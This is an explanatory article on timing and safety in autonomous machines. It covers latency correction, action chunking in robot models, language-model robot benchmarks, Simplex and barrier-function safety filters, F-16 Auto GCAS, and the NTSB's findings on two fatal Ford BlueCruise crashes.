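If each sensor reading includes the time it was taken, the software can correct for its age. Suppose a camera image shows the van 60 metres away, and the software recognises the van 0.2 seconds after the image was taken. The car has moved 4 metres by then, so the van is now 56 metres away. If the brakes need another 0.15 seconds to respond, the planning software should start its calculation from 53 metres. The sensors' clocks must agree, because a 50-millisecond difference between the camera's and the lidar's would make the same van appear in two places a metre apart.

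Prediction works well for the car's own movement, which the software can measure and has commanded. It is less reliable for the movement of other road users. If the vehicle ahead begins to brake at 8 m/s² just after the reading, a prediction that assumes a steady speed is wrong by 0.16 metres after 0.2 seconds and by 4 metres after one second. Prediction also cannot account for a child who ran into the road after the camera took the image.

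Another remedy is an interruptible algorithm, which finds a usable answer early and improves it until time runs out. For example, the planning software could first check a path that brakes to a stop in lane, then compare other paths and switch only if it found a better one. If each comparison takes 0.5 milliseconds, the software can make 140 in the 70 milliseconds allowed for planning. In a crowd, where each might take 2 milliseconds, it can make only 35. The car may then brake when a small swerve would have been better, but it will still have a checked path on time.

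A standard neural network can't work this way, because it has no list of objects halfway through its layers. Developers can add outputs to the earlier layers to get a rougher answer sooner.

Engineers also often pair a slow planner with a fast, simple controller. The planner might send a new path ten times a second, while the controller compares the car's movement with that path a hundred times a second and adjusts the steering and brakes. The controller relies mainly on wheel and inertial sensors, so it can correct for a gust or worn brake pads without waiting for image recognition. But it will follow an outdated path as precisely as a current one. Designers can limit this danger by making every path end in a stop, so that the car halts if the planner freezes.

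### Robots that plan several movements at once

The newest robot controllers, called vision-language-action models, make the timing problem harder. These large neural networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produce movement commands. If the robot needs 50 commands a second, a model that calculates them one at a time has 20 milliseconds for each, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls practically unattainable. The model that took 321 milliseconds would be 16 commands behind when it finished.

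These models therefore produce an action chunk, a sequence of perhaps 50 commands covering the next second. Many use flow matching, in which the model starts with random numbers in place of the commands and changes them in small steps until they form a plausible movement. Each step requires another calculation by the network, so engineers can save time by choosing fewer steps in advance. If they instead stopped the calculation halfway, the commands would still be partly random.

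The simplest way to use chunks is to carry out some of the commands and then wait for the next chunk, but this makes the robot stall between chunks (*FutureRTC*, 2026). If it carries out 25 commands and then waits for the time 16 more would take, it stands still 39% of the time.

To avoid the stalls, developers keep the robot moving while the model calculates the next chunk. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes the timing. In this example, the robot would carry out 9 of the 25 commands, and the model would then start calculating the next chunk from a new camera image. The robot would carry out the other 16 commands during the calculation, finishing them just as the new chunk was ready. By then, the first 16 commands of the new chunk would be out of date, so the robot would skip them.

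The new chunk may not fit the old one. If the old chunk moves the arm round a bottle on the left and the new one moves it round on the right, switching between them could jerk the arm into the bottle. In real-time chunking, a method developed by Black and colleagues, the old chunk fixes the beginning of the movement and the model fills in the rest, much as image software fills in the missing part of a picture.

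Overlapping makes the movement continuous but leaves a long gap before the robot can respond to a surprise. If something happens just after the camera takes an image, the model does not receive it until the next image, and then needs another 16 command periods to respond:

| Method | Time standing still per chunk | Longest wait before a surprise changes the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out 25 commands, then stop and compute | 0.32 s | 1.14 s |
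| Carry out 25 commands, computing during the last 16 | None | 0.82 s |
| Carry out 16 commands, computing all the time | None | 0.64 s |

In 0.82 seconds, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 82 centimetres, far enough to get in the way of a robot arm. Running the model continuously shortens the wait, but the wait can't fall below two full calculations unless the model gets faster or several copies run in turn. The methods that join chunks smoothly can also slow the response, because they keep new actions close to a plan made before the surprise. A robot near people therefore needs a faster response that bypasses the model, such as stopping the arm when its joints detect an unexpected force.

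### Language models as robot controllers

General-purpose language models can now control robots too, but they are even slower. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote, then made ten scored attempts at each task in new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

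Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. All nine models could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it upright, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The robot spent only a small fraction of each session moving.

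The scores and that idle time don't show whether simulated time kept running while a model computed. This matters most when the robot pours water from a kettle. If the simulation paused, a model could think for a minute mid-pour without spilling anything. If it kept running, water flowing at 20 millilitres a second would overfill a cup within that minute, unless the model had already written code to stop pouring. It matters less for most of the other tasks, because chess pieces and dishes stay where they are until the robot moves them. So Astra's result is good evidence that it can plan and carry out movements, but weak evidence that it can respond in time to a changing scene.

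Tests with physical machines leave no such doubt, because the real world doesn't pause while a model thinks. Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, stopped for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Three engineers had it drive a real Toyota Corolla round a course of cones in an empty car park, with a person's foot over the brake. It was the only one of four models to finish, and its successful second try took 5 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT peut conduire une Toyota Corolla à votre place, sans entraînement*. A human would have needed less than a minute.

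Much of the waiting comes from the way engineers connect a model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for a model response between them, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. Sending commands in batches is a form of action chunking, and it has the same drawback if someone moves a bottle partway through a batch.

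How well a language model controls a robot also depends on the layer between the model and the robot's joints. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. A badly chosen layer can hold a model back, however. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose from a list of ready-made movements on a two-armed robot and succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easy test. When it worked out movements directly from the camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test, though this required adjustments for the model's latency.

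Running a model on distant servers adds a further delay. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 works this way, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, and robots using it still handled car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories with 96% success. A robot handling parts can pause until the next command arrives, but a walking robot needs an onboard controller to keep its balance if it loses its connection mid-stride.

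Language models are improving very quickly at robot control, but they are not necessarily reacting faster. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots, and takes about 30 minutes per finished task, counting failed attempts. If progress continues at its pace since September, Playground expects the best model to finish nine in ten within a year, at about 3 minutes each. That saving would come entirely from fewer failed attempts, so the model could still pause just as long before each movement.

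## Checking commands before they reach the machine

A learned planner can propose a dangerous command in a scene that its developers never tested. Many machines therefore have a safety filter, a component that changes or blocks a proposed command that would break a stated safety limit. The filter only has to check whether the next command is safe, which is usually simpler than finding a good route or a comfortable speed.

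### A complex controller with a simple backup

In a common design called Simplex, a complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and, if danger is close, switches to a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. In a car, the complex controller might be a neural network, and the backup might be a short program that brakes hard while keeping the car in its lane.

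The monitor does not depend on how the neural network works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the network. But they still need some confidence in the network, because if its commands made the backup brake hard at every junction, other cars would keep hitting this one from behind.

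The monitor has to switch to the backup while the machine's brakes and steering are still enough for the backup to keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph (161 km/h) two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall. It has not crashed yet, but no backup can prevent the crash.

With the latency and hard braking assumed earlier, the backup needs 38.6 metres to stop the example car from 20 m/s. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, switching at that distance is too late, because the car may be 38.7 metres from the obstacle at one check and too close to stop by the next. The monitor has to allow for one more cycle of the worst command the network could send. If the network accelerates at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s, and it then needs 39.6 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup if the obstacle is closer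 than about 41.6 metres.

For machines with more complicated motion, engineers often can't calculate all the safe states in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the present state and check that it would bring the machine to a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a circling path clear of the terrain for an aircraft. A longer simulation lets the machine use more of its operating range, but prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation.

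The backup may itself be too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. For example, the software can require each new command to come with a complete plan for reaching safety. If the plan fails the check, the software rejects the command and carries out the last plan that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands.

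Designers must also decide when the backup should return control to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the car may alternate between accelerating and braking hard. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the car meets a stricter condition, such as having stopped.

### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used this design on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with stored terrain data. If the path is about to come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).

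In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet (5.2 km) to below 8,000 feet (2.4 km) in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

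In its undated page *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. That is plausible because, according to DefenceTalk, the Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, which is a rate of 12 in less than five years.

Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. In two cases, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that they would have acted too late to prevent a crash on their own. A count of saves also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it cannot confirm the claim in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of crashes.

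On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that will take control of the country's F-16s to avoid a crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

### Why Auto GCAS waits until the last moment

During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The developers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

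In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would consider interference by having them dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the timing of each recovery relative to the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. From the results, they chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before that moment, because a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up by then.

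Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 metres of altitude every second. If rolling level takes one second and the pull-up uses another 135 metres, recovery must start by about 235 metres. To avoid interfering, the system should wait until the aircraft is below about 385 metres.

Because the system acts so late, it has little room for error in its altitude or terrain data. If its attitude estimate were wrong, as Schiaparelli's was, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when it detects a fault in a part it depends on. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

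### The smallest safe change to a command

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. A control barrier function filter instead changes the planner's command only as much as necessary. Engineers first choose a quantity, h, that is positive when the machine is within its safety limit and zero at the limit. If a robot must stay at least 5 metres from a wall and its distance is d, then

h = d − 5

The filter restricts how fast this margin can shrink:

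rate of change of h ≥ −0.5 × h

Moving towards the wall at speed v reduces h by v metres every second, so the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5 × (d − 5)

At 15 metres the limit is 5 m/s, at 7 metres it is 1 m/s, and at 5 metres the robot may not approach at all. If the robot always moves at the limit, its margin after t seconds is the original margin times e^(−0.5t). A margin of 10 metres shrinks to 6.1 metres after one second and 0.8 metres after five, but never reaches zero.

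A real filter recalculates the speed at intervals. If the interval is 0.1 seconds, at least 95% of the margin is left at the end of each one. If the interval were longer than 2 seconds, the robot could cross the 5-metre line before the next calculation.

When the planner's command breaks the condition, the filter looks for the nearest command that satisfies it. The condition can usually take the form a·u + c ≥ 0, where u is the command, a describes how each part of the command changes the margin, and c covers everything else. Let s be the value of a·u + c for the planner's command u₀. If s is zero or more, the command passes unchanged. If s is negative, the shortest correction is in the direction of a, and it has to be just long enough to raise s to zero:

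u = u₀ − s × a / |a|²

Suppose the robot is 15 metres from the wall and the planner commands 7 m/s towards it and 3 m/s sideways. Only the speed towards the wall affects the margin, so a is (−1, 0), c is 5 and s is −2. The formula reduces the speed towards the wall to 5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 3 m/s.

### When the distance is wrong

The filter has to use an estimated distance. If the estimate is 15 metres but could be wrong by 2 metres, the filter should assume 13 metres and limit the speed to 4 m/s. Engineers call a filter robust if it allows for the worst error within a stated bound.

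But suppose the wall is really 7 metres away. The correct speed limit is then 1 m/s, and the guarantee fails because the error is 8 metres instead of 2. If the error stays the same, the robot crosses the 5-metre line after 0.6 seconds and touches the wall after about 4 seconds, when the filter still calculates a metre of margin.

A probabilistic filter instead allows a small chance of breaking the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, there is a 1% chance that the true distance is less than 12.7 metres, so the filter could permit 3.8 m/s. This suits random noise, which often has no strict maximum. However, the 1% applies to each estimate, so over 100 independent estimates the chance of at least one error beyond the margin is 63%. The standard deviation may also come from a Kalman filter that underestimates its errors. Engineers can instead use conformal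 prediction to set the margin from past errors, but this works only while conditions stay similar.

In a learned filter, a neural network sets how much margin to add. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared such a filter with several robust ones. Some robust filters test the condition at the estimated position and add a margin. Others look for a command that is safe at every position the machine might be in, which can leave the machine unable to choose a direction. For example, if a drone may be slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre, a turn that suits one position is wrong for the other.

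As a compromise, Rober and colleagues' new robust filter assumes the worst about how the margin would change without a new command, but uses the best estimate of how steering would change the margin. They trained the learned filter to imitate the robust one, then adjusted the learned filter in simulations that penalised both unsafe movements and unnecessary changes to the planner's commands.

They tested the filters in 1,000 simulated flights each, in which a four-rotor drone had to pass an obstacle. The drone's state estimate had a constant error within a known bound. These are the results for the larger of two error levels:

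| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ignores the error | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Safe at every possible position | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
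| New robust filter | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned filter | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

Neither the learned filter nor the most cautious existing filter had an unsafe flight, so the learned filter's main advantage was speed. Having no unsafe flights in 1,000 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Rober and colleagues also tried the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. It avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the learned filter and in seven of ten with the standard filter. With so few trials, this is weak evidence that the learned filter is better. If the filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the standard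 one about one time in ten by chance.

The researchers had also set the learned filter's error bound to cover errors they already knew about. The filter has no formal guarantee, because its network may add too little margin in conditions unlike those it was trained on. The new robust filter isn't always safe either, but it allows a quick check of whether a chosen command is safe for every error within the bound.

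### Drones with poor satellite positioning

Changing a learned program's commands can also do little good. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time on crossing and merging routes. A trained program on each drone chose once a second whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. The program worked well with accurate positions. The researchers then added position errors of up to 60 metres in each direction, chosen to make dangerous encounters look harmless.

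One study compared two filters that began by calculating the most dangerous situation consistent with the reported positions. The first used a barrier condition to check the program's choice and replaced that choice if necessary. The second gave the program the positions from the calculated situation as input and left its choice unchanged. With the setting that worked best, the second filter could make two drones seem up to 84 metres closer in each direction than reported.

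The first filter made no measurable difference. The second greatly reduced near-collisions, which Zongo and Wei defined as two drones passing within 100 metres:

| Strength of the interference | Near-collisions per simulation, no filter | With filtered positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over the levels tested, the filter reduced near-collisions from about 24 to 2 per 100 simulations. But with a good signal, they rose from about 2 to 8 per 100. These numbers are small, but false positions could plausibly cause this increase by making drones slow down for dangers that do not exist. A drone could turn the filter on only when its signal is poor, but it would need a reliable way to detect that.

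Zongo and Wei think the first filter failed because it looked only one second ahead, while the trained program had learned manoeuvres lasting many seconds. When they made the barrier condition much more sensitive to closing speed, the filter did worse than no filter. They also note that the filter had a hand-written condition and only three possible actions. This may be why barrier filters did better in Rober and colleagues' tests, where the obstacles stood still and the commands could vary smoothly.

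Zongo and Wei still see one advantage in filtering commands, because regulators can check the guarantee without having to trust the trained program. Their own results weaken that argument, since near-collisions between drones continued even though the filter almost always found an action that met its condition. One likely reason is that the filter's prediction was based on the other drone holding its speed, when that drone could change speed too.

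### Keeping industrial robots away from people

A person near a robot moves too, so the robot needs more room than it would to stop for a wall. Industrial robots that share a workspace with people often use a check called speed and separation monitoring. Scanners or cameras measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops if it is less than

S = v × (t + b) + r × t + B + m

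where v is the person's speed towards the robot, t is the robot's reaction time, b is its braking time, r is its speed, B is its braking distance and m is a margin. The margin covers measurement errors and how far a hand can reach into the area before the sensor detects it. If the system does not measure the person's speed, designers commonly assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

The warehouse robot in Or's example needs 0.95 metres to stop safely for a stationary object. Stopping takes one second, in which a person walking towards it covers 1.6 metres, so it needs to be 2.55 metres from the person. At half the speed, it would need only 1.46 metres, so it can keep working as someone approaches, provided it slows down in time.

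Someone running at 3 m/s would break the assumption, because the robot would need 3.95 metres at full speed. The check also fails if a pallet hides the person from the scanner. Larger distances protect against more of these cases, but they make the robot stop whenever someone walks past, so the factory has a reason to shorten them.

### When no command is acceptable

A barrier filter can also require braking that the machine cannot achieve. In the wall example, keeping to the speed limit as it falls requires a deceleration, in m/s², equal to half the current speed in m/s. At 5 m/s that is 2.5 m/s², which is easy for a car. But a car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from the wall, would have to brake at 10 m/s², and it can brake at only 7 m/s². The car could still stop before the 5-metre line, since it needs 38.6 metres and has 40, but no available command meets the filter's condition.

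Engineers can avoid this by defining the margin as the distance that would be left after braking to a stop, but such a formula is hard to find for a machine with complicated motion. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a backup controller, as Simplex does. Its filter predicts where the backup would take the machine and allows commands that leave the backup able to keep the machine safe. The backup's own command is always acceptable, so the filter always has at least one command it can allow.

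Van Wijk and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the machine's state by surrounding its predicted path with an envelope that must contain the true path. The envelope starts large and shrinks as measurements improve the estimate. Their proof assumes that measurement noise never exceeds a known limit and that the model of the machine's motion is exact. They tested the method only in simulation.

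Conflicts between different limits are harder to resolve. One limit may require the car to brake for a van ahead, while another forbids hard braking because a lorry is close behind. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit matters more. They also have to test separate protections together, because the protections can conflict, as the Superjet's did.

A filter can also keep a machine safe but stop it from doing its job. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) cites research showing that barrier filters can create unwanted resting points. Suppose a robot's planner steers straight towards a goal behind a pillar. The filter removes the forward motion, and since the command has no sideways part, the robot stops in front of the pillar and stays there. The planner has to find a way round, because the filter makes only the smallest change that keeps the robot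 safe.

Even a filter that prevents every collision can let a machine get into danger later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such filters check the next manoeuvre but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. For example, a delivery robot could take a series of safe detours and then run out of battery on a level crossing.

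### Hazards outside the filter's rules

A barrier filter can enforce only limits that engineers have expressed as numbers the machine can estimate. According to Or, the filter cannot determine by itself whether the state estimate is valid, whether site rules permit an action, or whether the action makes sense for the task. It also cannot slow the car for a van the detector has missed.

Some limits are easy to write but depend on something the machine cannot measure. A filter with a maximum water depth, for example, would not have stopped the Waymo car in San Antonio, because the car could not determine how deep the flood was.

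## Asking a person to take over or confirm

When a car's software misses a hazard or cannot judge it, many designs rely on a person, either in the driver's seat or working remotely. That person can help only if they have enough time to work out what is happening and respond.

### How long a driver needs

Suppose a driver assistance system is steering the example car at 20 m/s and sounds an alert when the stationary van is a distance d ahead. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 28.6 metres, so before braking must start, the driver has

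time available = (d − 28.6) / 20

That is 1.6 seconds if the van is 60 metres away and 3.6 seconds if it is 100 metres away.

A driver asked to take over first has to notice the alert, which a loud chime makes fairly easy. Understanding the scene takes longer, because a chime doesn't show which of the vehicles ahead has stopped. Some drivers see the hazard but expect the car to deal with it. The driver then has to act well, which may mean checking the next lane before swerving into it. A hand on the wheel shows that the driver has noticed the alert, but not that they will make the right manoeuvre.

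The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens. Drivers looked at something inside the car, and on rare occasions a hazard appeared just after they looked up, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they averaged 2 seconds and sometimes crashed.

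That half-second can decide whether the example car hits the van. If the van is 60 metres away when the driver looks up, the car stops just short of it if the driver brakes hard after 1.5 seconds, but hits it at 39 km/h if the driver takes 2 seconds.

The people in this experiment were already driving manually when the hazard appeared. Someone with their hands off the wheel has more to do and will probably take longer. The figures are also averages, so a system that allowed only 2 seconds would give many drivers too little time. An alert immediately before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, is useless even to a quick driver.

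### Why reliable automation reduces attention

People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, partly because they often overlook things they don't expect. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched very short clips of driving, half of which contained a hazard. Younger people needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, and older people needed a little under half a second. In another experiment, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people given a brief look at each scene missed 57% of the hazards.

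Drivers also relax with experience. Suppose a system needs the driver to take over once every 20,000 miles on average. After 10,000 miles, there is a 61% chance that the driver has never seen it fail. For such a driver, every glance at a phone has been harmless, and most people trust that experience more than a warning in the owner's manual.

Making the system more reliable can therefore improve safety less than the engineers expect. If the system fails once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of the failures, the driver will miss one failure every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable but the driver then misses 10% of the failures, the rate of missed failures stays the same.

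These numbers are invented, but studies of real driving have found the same tendency. Drivers using Level 2 systems look away from the road for longer and use their phones and screens more than when they drive manually. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The IIHS also compared crash rates for some Nissan and BMW models and found no safety benefit from Level 2 beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. Those cars dated from 2017 to 2019 or earlier, so newer systems may do better.

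### Monitoring hands and eyes

Manufacturers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The older method uses a sensor in the steering column to measure small turning forces from the driver's hands. The sensor is cheap, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while watching a film, and some people have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand. Drivers can also ignore the warnings for long periods. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the sensor detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time.

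A camera aimed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence, because software can estimate where the eyes are pointing. Such a camera would easily have detected that Uber's operator at Tempe, who was streaming a video, was looking away from the road. But it cannot detect whether a driver who is facing forward is daydreaming.

Another approach, used in some systems, is to share the steering with the driver and hold the car less precisely in the centre of the lane. Research that the NTSB cites found that this keeps drivers more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, so a hands-free system can't use it.

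### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system. On highways that Ford has mapped and approved, drivers can take their hands off the wheel while a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes. A driver who looks away from the road for 5 seconds gets an alert. If the driver still doesn't look back, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to 10 km/h or stops.

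In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart:

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75 mph (120 km/h); limit 70 mph | 72 mph (117 km/h); limit 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Clear view of the stationary vehicle | About 12 seconds | At least 5 seconds, unless another car was in the way |
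| What the driver was doing | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Probably using a phone, while drunk |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Monitor's assessment in the last 5 seconds | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
| Braking or swerving by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The driver in San Antonio had more than enough time to stop. At 75 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 163 metres to stop, and he had a clear view for about 400 metres. Even when the second alert sounded, he had about 3 seconds to spare. He evidently looked up long enough to end the alert, then went back to the screen. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

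The monitor still rated him as attentive because any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted its 5-second timer. Under this rule, a driver could look at the road only 4% of the time and never get an alert. The NTSB estimates he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds, but an image from its camera appeared to show her holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a parked Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The monitor recorded him as looking at the road whether he held the phone upright or sideways. Its camera faced the driver from the steering column, so it could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The test involved only one driver, but it shows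 that the monitor could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road.

She probably also had less time than the driver in San Antonio. The road curved, and investigators calculated that the stationary car would have been visible from at least 160 metres away with no traffic in between. An alert driver would have needed about 151 metres to stop at 71 mph, but only 79 at the 45 mph limit. A car ahead of the Ford may have blocked her view for part of the time, until it swerved round the stopped vehicles. Its driver reacted quickly enough to miss them, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

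### What the cars detected

In San Antonio, the computer that should have stored the data from the forward-facing sensors failed to record the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the stationary car. Other records show only that the moving car never requested emergency braking.

The Philadelphia data are more complete. Two seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably the one that had swerved. It then tracked no vehicle in its path for about a second. It detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres, and gave it a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. Emergency braking required a 5. Even immediate hard braking at that point would have cut the impact speed only from 72 to 64 mph.

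Earlier detection might not have been enough either. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it didn't slow down for vehicles its sensors had never recorded as moving. Ford wanted to avoid needless braking for distant signs and bridges the sensors might mistake for stopped cars. Like Uber at Tempe, Ford was relying on a person to catch what the software ignored. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times but didn't mention this limit.

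### The findings and Ford's response

In conclusions published on 31 March 2026, the NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, who had relied too much on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash also to alcohol. It listed the San Antonio car's failure to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it also blamed Ford for allowing hands-free driving so far above the speed limit.

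Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford has also said repeatedly that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention, as *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports. These statements are compatible with most of the findings, because the monitors worked as Ford designed them. But they don't address the criticism of the design. A monitor that accepts a fifth of a second as attention is a serious weakness in a system that depends on the driver's attention.

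Stricter rules already existed. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, requires more of a monitor before it will give a car its top rating:

| | Ford's monitor in these cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks away |
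| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | Must be detected |

The reset rule might have mattered most in San Antonio. The driver had already had two alerts, and a third might have prompted only another glance. If Ford had required a 2-second look at the road to reset the alerts, they would have kept escalating despite his brief glances, and the car might have begun to slow down by itself.

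The NTSB asked Ford to count drivers' repeated glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. At the time, drivers could switch the braking off, although neither of these two had. The NTSB also asked for tighter limits on speeding. Ford said it would consider the recommendations seriously, but it doesn't have to follow them, and they cover only new vehicles.

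Automatic braking that works at highway speed would make the driver's attention less critical. From September 2029, most new US cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night, and must at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before impact if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to crash data it cites, the lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

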